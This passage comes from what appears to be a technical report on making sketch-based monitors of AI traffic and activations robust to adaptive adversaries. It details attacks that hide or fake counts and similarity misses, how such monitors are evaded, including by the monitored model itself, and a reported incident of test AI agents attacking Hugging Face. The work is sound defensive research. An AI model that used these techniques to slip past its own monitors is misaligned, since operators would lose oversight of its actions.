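Flooding a Count-Min sketch with different records raises all its estimates at once. To raise them all by 1,000 in the full-size sketch, an adversary has to send 2.7 billion different records, while about 5,000 can raise the estimate for one chosen target by the same amount. Count Sketch is harder to flood because its typical error grows only with the square root of the number of different records, so doubling the error takes four times as many.

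An attacker can also evade a threshold set as a share of traffic by adding other traffic. Suppose the monitor flags every prompt above 0.01% of traffic. A campaign that sends its prompt 150,000 times among a billion records has a share of 0.015%, which triggers an alarm. If the attacker adds more than 500 million other records, the share drops below the threshold, and even exact counters would miss the campaign. A threshold on the count itself avoids this problem.

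### When the adversary sees only alarms

The attacks on AMS and on a Count-Min sketch with secret hash functions rely on exact estimates, but an adversary can attack Count Sketch with much less information.

*On the Robustness of CountSketch to Adaptive Inputs* (Cohen, Lyu and colleagues, 2022) showed that the classic estimator, which takes the median of the rows, fails after a number of queries roughly proportional to the sketch's size. It also proposed a more robust estimator, for a slightly modified sketch, that withstands a number of queries proportional to the square of the sketch's size. *Tricking the Hashing Trick* (Cohen, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) showed that no estimator can do much better. Its attack works on any correct estimator, even one the adversary knows nothing about, using a number of queries proportional to ℓ², where ℓ is the number of rows. The adversary learns only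 whether the program reports a particular key as a heavy hitter, which is similar to what a user learns from being blocked.

Each query in this attack is a complete vector of counts, which the program sketches with the same hash functions every time. The vector contains the target key with a randomly chosen count, and a "tail" of many other keys with counts of 1 or −1. By chance, each tail pushes the target's estimate slightly up or down. If the program reports the target, the tail is more likely to have pushed the estimate up. The adversary keeps the tails from those queries as they are, reverses the signs of the others, and adds all the tails together. The resulting vector does not contain the target, but its sketch looks as if the target were a heavy hitter.

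The number of queries needed depends on how quickly these small pushes add up. Let σ be the typical noise that one tail adds to one counter. Averaged over ℓ rows, the push on the target is about σ/√ℓ. Let a be the correlation between the adversary's guesses about the push directions and the true directions. After r queries, the combined push is about r·a·σ/√ℓ. Ordinary noise in a vector of this size grows only as √r·σ, so the push exceeds the noise once r is larger than about ℓ/a². For the classic estimator, a is constant, so r is proportional to ℓ. For an unknown estimator, the adversary is guaranteed a correlation of only about 1/√ℓ, so r is proportional to ℓ².

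If queries do not depend on the hash functions or earlier answers, a Count Sketch stays accurate for a number of queries that grows exponentially with ℓ, its number of rows. Ignoring constants, a sketch with 100 rows could answer a vast number of such queries but only about 10,000 from this adversary. The adversary can choose every query except the last in advance, so those queries look natural.

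The risk to a monitor depends on what counts as a query. If the operator starts a new sketch every hour with the same hash functions, an adversary can make about one query an hour, and 10,000 queries take more than a year. With the five rows used in earlier examples, 25 queries take about a day. But the adversary would have to control most of the traffic, because other users' records add noise. The tails also contain negative counts, which a log of prompts does not have, although the difference between two sketches may.

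Like the attack on Count-Min, this one produces a false alarm. Cohen and colleagues also apply it to the AMS sketch, where about ℓ² queries are again enough to mislead any correct estimator. The downward attack on AMS described earlier works only on estimators that average the sums, not on those that take medians.

### Hiding or inventing users

An adversary who knows the hash function can make HyperLogLog's estimate too high or too low. Each bucket records the longest run of leading zeros in the hash values it receives, and half of all identifiers have no such run. An attacker who opens many accounts and uses only those with identifiers in that half leaves every bucket at its lowest value. With 16,384 buckets, the standard formula then gives an estimate of about 24,000, whether there are one million accounts or ten million. If honest users have already filled the buckets, the new accounts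 don't change the estimate.

To inflate the estimate, the attacker needs, for each bucket, one identifier whose hash has a run of at least ten zeros. These 16,384 identifiers produce an estimate of 24 million users. Finding them takes about 170 million tries, which is easy if the attacker can make up identifiers but impractical if each one requires a new account. Hiding accounts takes less work, because the attacker only has to discard about half of them.

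A secret hash function prevents this kind of search, but an adversary who sees the exact estimate after every insertion can still learn whether a new identifier raised a bucket. Testing each identifier takes only one observation. Markelon and colleagues note that Paterson and Raynal found HyperLogLog vulnerable to adversaries, and that others had found the same of Bloom filters.

### Linear sketches and deletions

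Count-Min, Count Sketch and AMS are all linear sketches, which multiply the vector of counts by a fixed matrix. Researchers have proved that no small linear sketch can withstand an adaptive adversary who can both add and delete items.

The weakness arises because the matrix has far fewer rows than there are possible items, so some nonzero vectors of counts must give a sketch of zero. For example, if two items have the same sign in a single AMS sum and counts of 5 and −5, Z is 0 but F₂ is 50. Adding such a vector to the stream leaves all the counters unchanged, so no formula applied to the sketch can detect it.

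An insider who knows the matrix can calculate these vectors directly. Hardt and Woodruff (2013) showed that an outsider can find vectors that are nearly as good by watching the answers, no matter which correct estimator the program uses. According to Cohen and colleagues, this attack needs many more queries than the one on Count Sketch and has the opposite effect. It produces large vectors that are almost invisible to the sketch, while the Count Sketch attack makes an absent key look frequent.

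Woodruff and Zhou combine this result with work by Gribelyuk and others from 2024 and 2025. Together, these papers show that a linear sketch needs memory that grows as a power of n to estimate norms or the number of distinct items against an adaptive adversary in a turnstile stream. Ordinary sketches need memory that grows only with log n or a power of it. For prompts, n is the number of possible texts, so a sketch whose memory grows as a power of n is infeasible.

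The result does not apply to every monitor. A log that only grows is not a turnstile stream, and Woodruff and Zhou describe methods for logs of this kind that withstand adaptive input with little extra memory. A thirty-day window does involve deletions, but the operator makes them on a fixed schedule, so an adversary must wait a month to undo a probe, and no count becomes negative. The difference between two hourly sketches is closer to the theorem's setting, because users influence both hours and can make a count rise or fall.

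The theorem also leaves open whether methods other than linear sketches can do better. Woodruff and Zhou present a method for F₂ that withstands adaptive insertions and deletions, and its memory grows only as a power of log n. The limits are stricter against a white-box adversary, such as an insider who can see everything. Ajtai and colleagues proved that, in general, no method can estimate norms against such an adversary with memory much smaller than n.

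### Finding a near neighbour that the index misses

An LSH index misses some similar pairs because they share no bucket in any table. To reuse a flagged prompt, an adversary could look for a close variant that the index misses.

An adversary who tries random variations needs about 1/δ attempts to find a miss, where δ is the probability that the index misses a similar item. Kapralov and colleagues showed that an adversary who learns from each answer can be much faster. They studied bit strings, where each table compares a few positions and the distance between two strings is the number of positions where they differ.

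Suppose the index contains the string 00000000 and has three tables, which compare positions 1 and 4, positions 2 and 4, and positions 3 and 7. The adversary doesn't know these positions. They start with the stored string and flip bits in random order, for example 5, 3, 1 and 4, until the index no longer finds a match. Flipping bit 3 stops the third table from matching, and flipping bit 1 stops the first. Only the second table still matches, so bit 4, which ends the last match, must be one of its positions. The adversary then returns to the original string and flips only bit 4, which stops the first two tables from matching.

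The adversary then repeats the procedure from this new string and discovers that flipping either bit 3 or bit 7 removes the match in the last table. The resulting string differs from the stored string in only two positions, but the index doesn't find it. Of the 28 ways to flip two bits, only two have this effect.

Each round removes at least one of the tables in which the two strings still collide, and a binary search keeps each round short. The full search takes on the order of log(cr) · log(1/δ) queries, where the index should find a match within distance r and return none beyond distance cr. If cr is 60 and δ is one in a million, random search takes about a million queries, while the adaptive search takes about 80 times a constant.

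The proof requires a stored item with no others nearby. Otherwise, the index may return a different item, and the adversary can't tell which tables still match. Kapralov and colleagues also tested the attack on real datasets, including handwritten digits and records of website visits, with up to 10,000 items each. On most datasets, the attack reliably found queries that the index missed only at distances much larger than r, where the index isn't guaranteed to find a match.

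A prompt is harder to manipulate than a string of bits because the adversary can't flip one bit at a time. Changing a word moves the whole embedding and may change many hash values at once. But an index that misses 2% of similar pairs will miss about one random rewording in fifty, so a patient user can find a miss by trying rewordings at random. The adaptive attack matters more if the operator has added tables to make misses very rare. Attackers have also evaded similarity monitors that protect classifiers.

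Large campaigns are harder to hide this way. If the index already contains thousands of similar prompts, a new version has to avoid sharing a bucket with any of them.

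## Making a sketch withstand chosen inputs

An operator can stop many of these attacks without any new theory by limiting what an adversary learns while a sketch is in use. Against better-informed adversaries, the operator needs summaries that use no random choices, or many copies of a sketch that each reveal very little. These defences usually take more memory, and several exist only as theorems.

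### Secret keys and delayed answers

The defence with the least overhead is a keyed hash function, such as HMAC or SipHash, whose values nobody can predict without a secret key. Unlike (ax + b) mod p, these functions stay unpredictable even to someone who has learned many of their values. A key takes up a few bytes and stops users from searching for collisions on their own computers, though it does not stop an insider, or a model that can read the monitor's settings.

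Keeping a sketch's hash functions and counters secret is not enough if an attacker can see its estimates, because the attacker can use those estimates to work out which items collide with the target. This is why secrecy barely reduced the errors in the tests by Markelon and colleagues.

Changing the key limits how long the adversary can use what they have learned. Finding a cover for the full-size Count-Min sketch from its estimates could take 31 million insertions, and a log that receives a billion records a day gets about 42 million an hour. If the key changes every hour, the adversary would have to supply about three quarters of all records to finish the search in time.

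However, the operator can't merge sketches from different hours. This hardly matters for counting how often a prompt appears, because adding its 24 hourly estimates gives a daily total whose error bound is the same fraction of the traffic, though each hour adds its own small chance of failure. But the operator can't add hourly counts of distinct accounts, because the total would include an account once for every hour it was active.

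Delaying the answers protects the sketch much better. Suppose the operator draws a new key every hour, acts on the results only when the hour is over, and never uses that key again. Nothing users see during the hour depends on the current key, so their input can't depend on it either. The ordinary guarantees then hold in full, even if users study every block from earlier hours. But a campaign can run for up to an hour before the operator reacts. The argument also no longer applies if the same sketch stays in use after its answers are released, and Woodruff and Zhou list adversaries with delayed observations as a subject for future research.

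### Summaries without random choices

Misra-Gries has no key to protect. With a million counters, its error bound for a billion records is just under 1,000, and this bound holds even if users, the monitored model and insiders can see all the counters. That makes it the obvious choice for finding frequent prompts in a log that only grows.

The method can't handle deletions, but an operator can keep a separate summary for each day and delete the oldest one to move the thirty-day window forward. To estimate a prompt's count over the window, the program adds up the thirty daily estimates. The sum is too low by at most 30,000.

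Flooding the log still raises the error bound, but the operator can see this happening by keeping a single exact counter of the total.

The guarantee also depends on how the program identifies prompts. If it uses eight-byte hash values, someone who knows the hash function can find two prompts with the same value after about five billion tries, and the program would count them as one prompt. A 16-byte cryptographic hash makes finding such a pair infeasible and adds only 8 MB for a million counters. The DataSketches version of Misra-Gries samples its counters at random, so it is not deterministic.

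Frequent Directions gives the same kind of protection for activations. But the permitted error grows with the total energy, so a few unusually long activations can hide weaker directions. Scaling every activation to length 1 before sketching limits how much any one token can contribute.

### Count-Keeper and its warning flags

Markelon and colleagues propose Count-Keeper for operators who want to keep using sketches of counts. It combines a Count-Min sketch with a HeavyKeeper table of the same shape. The Count-Min sketch can err only by overestimating a count and, under an assumption the researchers consider reasonable in practice, the HeavyKeeper table can err only by underestimating it.

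Suppose a prompt's Count-Min counter stands at 1,000, and the HeavyKeeper entry in the same position shows that another prompt has occurred at least 900 times. The first prompt can then account for at most 100 of the 1,000. Count-Keeper corrects its estimates this way, and Markelon and colleagues report that on honest streams its estimates are typically at least twice as accurate as Count-Min's.

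Count-Keeper also makes attacks harder. Finding a suitable cover takes about twice as many queries, and the cover causes at most half as much error. This weakens the attack but doesn't prevent it, because an adversary can compensate by sending more records. The warning flags may be more useful. If other items dominate a prompt's counters, Count-Keeper can mark the prompt's estimate as suspicious, and the operator can count the prompt exactly in the stored text before blocking anyone. However, Count-Keeper at least doubles the memory needed, and if the log only grows, Misra-Gries gives a firm bound with less memory.

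### Switching between copies

F₂, the sum of squared counts, has no small deterministic summary. Cohen, Singhal and Stemmer (2025) point out in *Breaking the Quadratic Barrier* that a mergeable sketch for estimating the number of different accounts must also be random to be both small and accurate on all inputs.

Ben-Eliezer and colleagues introduced a defence for these quantities called sketch switching. It hides the random choices of each copy of a sketch until that copy is no longer needed:

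1. The program creates many copies of an ordinary sketch, each with its own hash functions, and makes one of them active. It publishes an estimate of zero.
2. It updates every copy with every record.
3. While the active copy's estimate stays close to the published figure, the program keeps publishing the old figure.
4. When the estimate has moved by a factor of 1 + ε, the program publishes the new estimate, retires the active copy for good and activates the next one.

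With an ε of 0.1, a published figure of 1,000 accounts stays at 1,000 until the active copy's estimate passes 1,100.

If the published figure never changed again, the stream the adversary went on to send would not depend on the active copy's hash functions, because nothing published so far came from that copy. The ordinary guarantee would therefore cover that stream. The real stream is identical until the figure changes, so the active copy is accurate up to that moment, and the program never uses it afterwards.

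The number of copies depends on how many times the answer changes, known as the flip number. A quantity that grows from one to a billion in steps of 10% changes ln(10⁹)/ln(1.1) ≈ 217 times. Halving ε roughly doubles this number, which grows only with the logarithm of the stream's length.

A working system needs more copies. In the version that Woodruff and Zhou analyse, the program publishes a new figure whenever the estimate moves by ε/2, and each copy has to be accurate to within ε/8. For a quantity that only rises, steps of 5% give about 425 changes. (Their theorem, which also covers other quantities, sets aside as many copies as there could be changes of ε/8, or about 1,650 here.)

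Even so, the memory and computation required can be modest. A HyperLogLog sketch that almost always stays within 1.25% needs about 90 KB, so 425 copies take 38 MB. At a billion records a day, this requires about five million updates per second, which one server can manage. Retired copies can also be restarted with new hash functions, because the records they missed eventually become a negligible part of the total. The total grows a hundredfold in only 48 steps of 10%, so with about 50 copies in rotation, each would miss no more than about 1% of it. Woodruff and Zhou describe a saving of this kind.

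Switching is less attractive for detecting frequent prompts, because Misra-Gries provides the same protection with 16 MB. If the monitor publishes only alarms, each alarm counts as a change, so a day with 20 alarms requires 20 copies of the full-size Count-Min sketch, or 2.2 GB. An adversary can also use up the copies by making prompts frequent enough to trigger alarms.

Sketch switching stops an adversary who sees the published answers, but not an insider who can read the hash functions of copies not yet in use. It also becomes more complicated across many machines. According to Woodruff and Zhou, researchers have shown that robustness adds almost no communication when a server tracks the total number of items at many sites, but how much it adds for most other quantities is still unknown.

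### One very reliable sketch

The computation-paths method uses a single sketch. The program rounds the sketch's answers in the same way, so they rarely change, and sets the failure probability so low that the sketch is probably accurate on every stream the adversary could send.

The sketch's answers determine how the adversary continues, so it is enough to count the possible sequences of answers. If the answer changes 217 times during a billion records, there are about 2⁵¹⁰⁰ ways to choose when the changes happen, without counting the values the answers take. The failure probability δ for each sequence therefore has to be below 2⁻⁵¹⁰⁰. The AMS estimator's memory is proportional to the logarithm of 1/δ, so the sketch becomes about 770 times as large as one with a δ of 1%. Keeping 217 separate copies takes about 470 times the memory of that 1% sketch, rather than 217 times, because each copy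 needs a δ somewhat below 1%.

Another obstacle is that a program that draws its hash functions from a 128-bit key has only 2¹²⁸ possible sets of them. If even one set fails on some stream, the failure probability for that stream is at least 2⁻¹²⁸. The program would need thousands of truly random bits or have to rely on a cryptographic assumption. Woodruff and Zhou recommend computation paths mainly when the operator wants an extremely small failure probability anyway.

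### Estimating only the increase

Sketch switching wastes memory because every copy estimates the whole quantity, even though it has grown only slightly since the last answer. Suppose F₂ was a million at the last answer and has since risen by about 100,000. To estimate the new total to within 1%, the program has to estimate the increase only to within about 10%. Sketches for F₂ need memory proportional to one over the squared error, so a 10% error takes a hundredth of the memory of a 1% error.

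Difference estimators, which estimate how much a quantity has grown since a chosen moment, use this saving. The program takes one accurate estimate each time the quantity doubles and adds estimated increases to it in between. After five small steps, it adds one estimate for steps one to four and another for step five. After six steps, it replaces the estimate for step five with one that covers steps five and six. The pattern follows the binary digits of the number of steps, so the program never adds up more than a few estimates, and it reveals each only once.

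Sketch switching for F₂ needs memory proportional to 1/ε³. Difference estimators reduce this to 1/ε², ignoring logarithmic factors, which is the same as ordinary sketches need. Woodruff and Zhou therefore conclude that robustness requires almost no extra memory in insertion-only streams for several central problems, including F₂, distinct items and heavy hitters.

"Almost nothing" leaves out large constants. In Woodruff and Zhou's version, which they simplified for readability, each component has an error of ε/(1000 log(1/ε)), or about 0.003% for an ε of 0.1. An AMS estimator this accurate needs nearly 18 billion running sums, more than the number of entries in an exact table for a billion prompts. A practical version would presumably use far looser settings, but an operator would have to test how loose they can be. Until that testing is done, sketch switching is easier to build and check.

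### Hiding the random choices with noise

Hassidim and others used differential privacy, which normally protects people in a dataset, to hide a sketch's random choices. Their method keeps many copies of the sketch and bases each answer on all of them.

Roughly, the program looks for a value that about half of the copies' estimates exceed. It adds random noise to the number of estimates above the value, so an adversary can't tell whether any single copy's estimate was among them. Each answer still reveals a little about every copy, but after t answers the total leak is only about √t times as large as after one. The noise therefore has to grow in proportion to √t, and the number of copies has to grow with it to keep the noise small by comparison. Rounds in which the published answer stays the same add almost nothing to the leak.

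For 217 changes, the square root is about 15, but constant factors make the number of copies needed much larger. Cohen and colleagues give a formula for how the leaks add up. If the total privacy loss may be at most 1, with a failure probability of one in a million, the typical noise for 217 answers is about 80 votes. The program would need at least several hundred copies to outweigh that noise, which is more than switching needs. For a million answers, the noise rises to about 5,400 votes, and the method needs fewer than a million copies. It therefore suits quantities that change often, especially those that can fall as well as rise.

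### Counting accounts across many queries

A monitor that counts how many accounts sent each of many prompts has to use the same hash function for all its sketches so that they can be merged. Every count it returns therefore reveals something about that function.

Cohen, Singhal and Stemmer study this problem for the bottom-k sketch, which is related to HyperLogLog. The program hashes each account to a number between 0 and 1 and keeps the k smallest. If k is 100 and the largest number it keeps is 0.001, there are about 100/0.001 = 100,000 accounts. An adversary who finds out which accounts have small hash values can distort the estimate. The standard estimator fails after a number of adaptive queries roughly proportional to k. Adding noise raises the limit to about k² queries, and a known attack prevents any estimator from doing much better in general.

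Their new estimators limit how often each account can appear in queries, instead of the total number of queries. The number of queries they can answer grows exponentially with k, as long as no account appears in more than about k²α⁴ of them, where α is the relative error. With k = 10,000 and an error of 10%, that is about 10,000 queries per account, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. An account that appeared in one query every hour would reach the limit after about 14 months.

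One of the estimators tracks these appearances on the server and stops using an account once it reaches the limit. The estimates remain accurate while such accounts make up at most a fraction α of the sketch. Cohen and colleagues found gains of 12 to 100 times in simulations with uniform data and with Pareto-distributed data, in which a few keys appear very often. The method suits ordinary traffic, where most accounts send few of the prompts that a monitor queries. It is weaker against a campaign that uses the same accounts in every query, because nearly all the accounts in the campaign's sketches might reach the limit.

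### Streams with deletions

The methods whose memory depends on how often the answer changes need much more of it when counts can fall. An adversary who repeatedly adds and removes the same item in an otherwise empty stream changes the answer at every step. With a billion steps, switching would need a billion copies of the sketch, and adding noise would reduce this only to tens of thousands at best.

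Linear sketches cannot solve the problem either, as explained in the previous section. Until recently, many researchers conjectured that any robust method for estimating F₂ and similar quantities in long turnstile streams needs memory proportional to n, the number of possible items.

Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues refuted this conjecture in *Adversarial Robustness on Insertion-Deletion Streams* (2026). They observe that a linear sketch makes all its random choices at the start, so an adversary has the whole stream to discover them. Their method starts new sketches while the stream is running. Each has fresh hash functions but contains none of the earlier updates.

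Let z be the vector of counts when the new sketch starts, and q the changes since then. The program has to estimate the squared length of z + q. An old sketch covers z and a new one covers q. If z and q are perpendicular, the squared lengths simply add up, by Pythagoras' theorem. Otherwise, the program needs to know something about how z and q are related. It therefore maintains a guess z′ for the old vector, in sketched form, and divides the work among three parts:

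- The estimator adds the squared lengths of z − z′ and z′ + q.
- The corrector uses the old sketch to check whether this sum is close to the squared length of z + q. If it is not, the corrector supplies the answer.
- The learner then improves the guess z′.

Suppose that z is (3, 4) and the guess z′ is (0, 0). Someone removes three copies of the first item, so q is (−3, 0). The estimator adds the squared lengths of z − z′ and z′ + q, which are 25 and 9, and gets 34. The true value is 4² = 16, so the corrector detects an error. The estimate can be wrong only if z − z′ and z′ + q are not perpendicular, so the error shows that z has a component along q. The learner moves the guess in that direction, at best to (3, 0). The estimator then adds 16 and 0 and gets the correct value. If someone also removes the four copies of the second item, the estimator makes one more mistake, and the learner can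 complete the guess.

An adversary can therefore force mistakes, but each one improves the guess. Gribelyuk and colleagues prove that every correction reduces the squared distance between z and z′ by at least a fraction of about ε². If this squared distance starts at 10¹⁸, as it could after a billion copies of one prompt, an ε of 0.1 allows about 4,100 corrections before it falls below 1. The adversary learns about the old sketch only from corrections, so that sketch has to withstand only that many adaptive queries. To protect the new sketch too, the program applies the same method to z′ + q.

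The resulting estimate of F₂ is accurate to within a factor of 1 + ε, and the memory needed grows only as a power of log n and 1/ε. The same paper uses this estimate to find L2 heavy hitters, the items whose counts are a large fraction of the L2 norm. To test each item of interest, as Woodruff and Zhou explain, the program calculates how much F₂ would rise if the item's count were somewhat higher. Because F₂ is the sum of the squared counts, the rise is larger for an item that is already frequent.

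*Adversarial Robustness for Small Frequency Moments and a Weak Equivalence Theorem* (Gribelyuk, Lin and colleagues, July 2026) extended the method to all sums of counts raised to a power between 0 and 2. These include the number of different items, for which earlier robust low-memory methods could guarantee only an estimate within a constant factor of the true value. The extended method also covers entropy, which a monitor could use to detect traffic becoming concentrated on a few prompts. For powers above 2, the best known robust methods still need memory that grows as a power of the stream's length.

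Neither paper lists an implementation or an experiment among its contributions, and the memory bounds in their theorems have unspecified powers of log n and 1/ε. If the program identifies prompts by 64-bit hash values, log₂ n is 64. 64³ is about 262,000, but 64⁵ is over a billion, so a fifth power would already rule out any saving over an exact table for a billion prompts.

The test for heavy hitters is also demanding, because it must estimate F₂ to within ε²/100, which is 0.01% for an item whose count is a tenth of the L2 norm. Even an ordinary AMS estimator needs 1.6 billion running sums for that accuracy, or about 13 GB at eight bytes each.

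For AI logs, the results therefore mainly give reason to expect better methods later. An operator can compare two hours of traffic by keeping a separate deterministic summary for each and subtracting the estimates. The new method is also not linear, so adding the counters from two machines doesn't automatically give the summary of their combined traffic.

### Similarity search

Noise cannot protect an LSH index in the same way, because the index has to return a stored item. Andoni and colleagues propose several ways around this.

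One defence is to return a random item from all those close enough to the query. This choice is called fair because it favours no item, and it reveals little about the hash functions. The search slows down if many more items are moderately similar to the query than very similar, which is likely in a log full of prompts built from the same templates.

Another design divides the stored items into groups and checks only whether each group contains a close item. The program can protect these yes-or-no answers with noise, then search all of one group that seems to contain a close item. The speed no longer depends on the data, but the index needs about √Q copies of its tables to answer Q adaptive queries. In the earlier example of a billion records with a ρ of 0.26, an index built for a million queries would need about 100 times the memory of an ordinary one, and each search would take about 150,000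 steps instead of 220, ignoring constants. A third design is faster, but in an example with bit strings it takes fewer than √n steps only if the index may return items more than about 3.4 times the target distance away.

The strongest guarantee covers every possible query at once. Adaptive queries then can't help the adversary, because there is probably no query that the index gets wrong. This guarantee multiplies the memory by d, the number of dimensions. For a monitor that checks a billion records a day, √Q is about 31,600, so multiplying by d takes less memory when d is a few hundred.

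All of these guarantees hold only if later changes to the stored items do not depend on the index's answers. A log violates this condition because each new prompt is first a query and then a stored item. A fixed list of known attacks satisfies it, but may not need an index. Comparing 11,600 new prompts per second with a million stored embeddings of 384 numbers takes about 4.5 trillion multiplications per second, which a single accelerator can handle. This direct comparison uses no randomness and finds every stored embedding within the chosen distance.

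### Insiders who can see everything

Fresh hash functions and noise do not protect a sketch from a white-box adversary who can read them as soon as the program draws them. Misra-Gries and Frequent Directions still work against such an adversary. For some other tasks, cryptography protects against adversaries with limited computing power.

This defence relies on the difficulty of finding a nonzero vector of counts that gives a linear sketch of zero. Such vectors exist, but finding one can be extremely hard. In the Short Integer Solution problem, the task is to find a nonzero vector of small whole numbers that a given random matrix of whole numbers turns into zero, keeping only remainders after division by a fixed number. Cryptographers believe that no practical algorithm can solve this problem for suitable sizes. An insider who knows the sketch's whole matrix may therefore still be unable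 to construct a misleading stream.

Woodruff and Zhou describe methods of this kind that recover a vector exactly if it is sparse, meaning that it has only a few nonzero entries, and detect when it is not. An operator might use one to compare a log with its backup, since the difference between their counts is sparse if only a few records are missing. Finding such methods for vectors that are only approximately sparse remains an open problem.

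Estimates of size are much cruder. For the L2 norm, Woodruff and Zhou give an approximation factor of M√(n/r), where M is the largest count, n is the number of possible items and r is the number of entries in the sketch. With a billion possible items, counts of up to 10 and a million entries, the estimate could be off by a factor of more than 300.

An adversary with little memory may be easier to resist. Woodruff and Zhou mention new work on this case, which might include a monitored model that keeps few notes between sessions. An insider with write access is a more immediate problem, because the white-box theory assumes the adversary can read the sketch but not change it. Someone who can overwrite the counters can hide a campaign from any of these methods, unless a person outside their control holds another copy.

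## Assembling, testing and acting on a sketch-based monitor

An operator has to combine several of these methods, because each summary supports only one kind of query. *Sketchy With a Chance of Adoption* (Liu, Namkung and colleagues, 2020) lists combining different types of sketch and verifying their accuracy after deployment among the open problems of network monitoring. Accuracy tests on AI logs are even harder to find. The following design is therefore only an illustration, and most of the test results come from networks and web services.

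### A monitor in one gigabyte

Suppose that an operator has 1 GB of memory to monitor a billion tool calls a day and the activations of the 80-layer model.

| Summary | Memory | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Misra-Gries with a million counters | 16 MB | The most frequent calls, with counts too low by at most 1,000 |
| Count-Min with 19 rows of 2,718,282 counters | 413 MB | An upper limit on the count of any call |
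| 1,000 HyperLogLog sketches | 12 MB | How many accounts used each of 1,000 tools or web domains, with a standard error of 0.8% |
| 80 Frequent Directions sketches with 200 rows | 524 MB | The main directions of each layer's activations |

This leaves roughly 35 MB for tests. The faster version of Frequent Directions, with 400 rows, would take 1.05 GB by itself, so it doesn't fit. If many machines run the model, a central server can hold the counting summaries, but activations are too large to send, so each machine needs its own 524 MB for Frequent Directions. The central server then merges the results.

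Count-Min is the hardest part of the monitor to justify, because using its 413 MB for more Misra-Gries counters instead would reduce the error bound from 1,000 to about 37. It is worth including only if the operator wants to subtract one day's counts from another's or to check one summary against the other. The check works because the true count must lie between the Misra-Gries estimate, which is never too high, and the Count-Min estimate, which is never too low.

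The design can report that a call occurred about 50,000 times, that a tool suddenly has twice as many users, or that a layer's activations have a new main direction. It cannot distinguish a call that occurred 50 times from one that never did. Huang, Sheng and colleagues describe the same weakness in network measurement, where the error bounds are useful for only a few heavy flows (streams of packets between two computers) and the estimates for the rest have serious errors. The design also cannot list the accounts it has counted, recognise a paraphrase or show the order of events.

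### Why 19 rows

A δ of 0.01, which gives five rows, is enough for a single lookup. But over a million lookups, an average of up to 10,000 estimates could be more than 1,000 too high, and each could cause a false alarm if the alarm threshold is 1,000.

The probability that at least one estimate is bad is at most the sum of the individual probabilities, even if the errors are related. To limit this sum to 1%, the operator divides 0.01 by a million, which gives a δ of 10⁻⁸ and 19 rows. Looking up the same key again during the day requires no more rows, because overcounts never fall in a log that only grows. An overcount that is below 1,000 at midnight was therefore below 1,000 all day.

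This calculation is valid only if the choice of keys does not depend on the sketch's estimates. A monitor that searches the day's calls for the highest estimates in effect looks up every call. For a billion different calls, it would need a δ of 10⁻¹¹, which means 26 rows and 565 MB, more than the budget allows. The design avoids this by looking up the keys that Misra-Gries has stored, which do not depend on Count-Min's hash functions.

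Ting (2018), in *Count-Min*, finds that fewer, wider rows are generally better for a fixed amount of memory. The same 413 MB could hold five rows of 10.3 million counters instead of nineteen narrower ones. If every call were different, the average counter would then hold 97 calls instead of 368, but the bound that covers a million keys would rise from 1,000 to about 3,900. Five wide rows are more accurate on ordinary traffic but give less protection against the worst possible input.

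An operator can use the sketch's own counters to estimate how large its errors are on the actual traffic. *Precise Error Estimation for Sketch-based Flow Measurement* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2021) starts from the fact that a key that never occurred has a true count of zero, so any value in its counters is error. The counters in a row therefore show how large errors typically are. For r rows, the program computes p = δ^(1/r) and sorts the counters of one row. The estimated error bound is the value that a fraction p of them reach or exceed.

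With 19 rows and a δ of 10⁻⁸, p is 0.38. If 1,000 frequent calls made up 90% of the traffic and all other calls were different from one another, the estimated bound would be about 39 instead of 1,000. Chen and colleagues tested the method on synthetic data and on traffic from an internet backbone, a data centre and a denial-of-service attack. They report that it was 20 to 700 times more accurate than the worst-case bound.

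However, the estimate describes typical keys and does not reveal a targeted attack. An adversary who sends a cover for one call raises only 19 of the sketch's 52 million counters, which barely changes the sorted list.

### Comparing estimates with known counts

The most direct test is to count some keys exactly. The program applies a separate, secret hash function to each key and keeps an exact counter for every key whose hash value ends in ten zero bits. This selects one key in 1,024, so a billion different calls would need about a million counters, which take 12 MB. Every server selects the same keys and counts them from their first occurrence. A random sample of records would not work, because it would miss most occurrences of each call.

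If none of the million estimates is off by more than 1,000, the operator can be 95% confident that no more than about three keys in a million have errors above that bound. But the operator learns little about frequent calls from the sample, because if the log contains 200 of them, there is an 82% chance that the sample includes none.

The operator can fill this gap with planted records, which are invented tool calls sent through the same path as real ones. For example, the operator can send one call 5,000 times and another 50,000 times, then compare the estimates with these numbers. Some planted calls should differ only in spacing or in a timestamp, to test whether the program gives them the same key. The operator can also look up keys with a true count of zero, which doesn't require sending anything. Ting describes an earlier method that averages the estimates for several such keys and uses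 the result to correct the estimates for other keys.

Other planted records should arrive just as one sketch ends and the next begins. Namkung, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Telemetry Retrieval Inaccuracy in Programmable Switches*, found large errors at this point. They replayed internet traffic through a network switch and compared its Count-Min sketch with a software version that paused the traffic while it read and reset the counters. Up to 98% of the counters differed. With a new sketch every second, the switch's error was up to 94 times higher than expected, because packets kept arriving during the 0.4 seconds it took to read and reset about 65,000 counters.

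Namkung and colleagues reduced the error by more than 97%. One of their solutions alternates between two copies of the sketch. Another leaves the counters running and subtracts the previous reading from the current one, which works for linear sketches such as Count-Min. An hourly sketch on an ordinary server should have smaller errors, because reading it takes a much smaller fraction of the counting period. The test still matters, because the theorems about sketches assume that the program counts every record once and in the right period.

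### Replaying incidents and simulating attackers

Tests with known counts only check whether the estimates are right. To check whether the monitor would reveal anything important, the operator can replay the logs of past incidents through the whole system. The replay has to include a full day of ordinary traffic, because overcounts grow with the length of the stream and an incident replayed by itself would look too easy to detect. The operator records whether an alarm went off, how long it took and how many alarms were false. Repeating the replay with half or a tenth of the incident's records shows how small a campaign the monitor can detect.

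For some incidents, frequency is the wrong thing to measure. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to an account quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Hugging Face's investigators recovered about 17,600 of the attacker's actions and grouped them into about 6,280 clusters. Even if all the actions in a cluster had the same key, the average count per key would be less than three. The counting summaries in this design could not distinguish such counts from zero among a billion calls.

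The operator can also ask red teams, people who play the attackers, to try to defeat the monitor. Each team should see only what the adversary it plays would see. One team can play ordinary users, who learn only which accounts the operator blocks. Others can play the monitored model or an insider with a copy of the sketches.

Each team also needs a realistic limit on accounts, requests and time. If the users' team could see exact estimates, it would probably succeed as easily as Markelon and colleagues did, but its success would not show what a blocked user can achieve.

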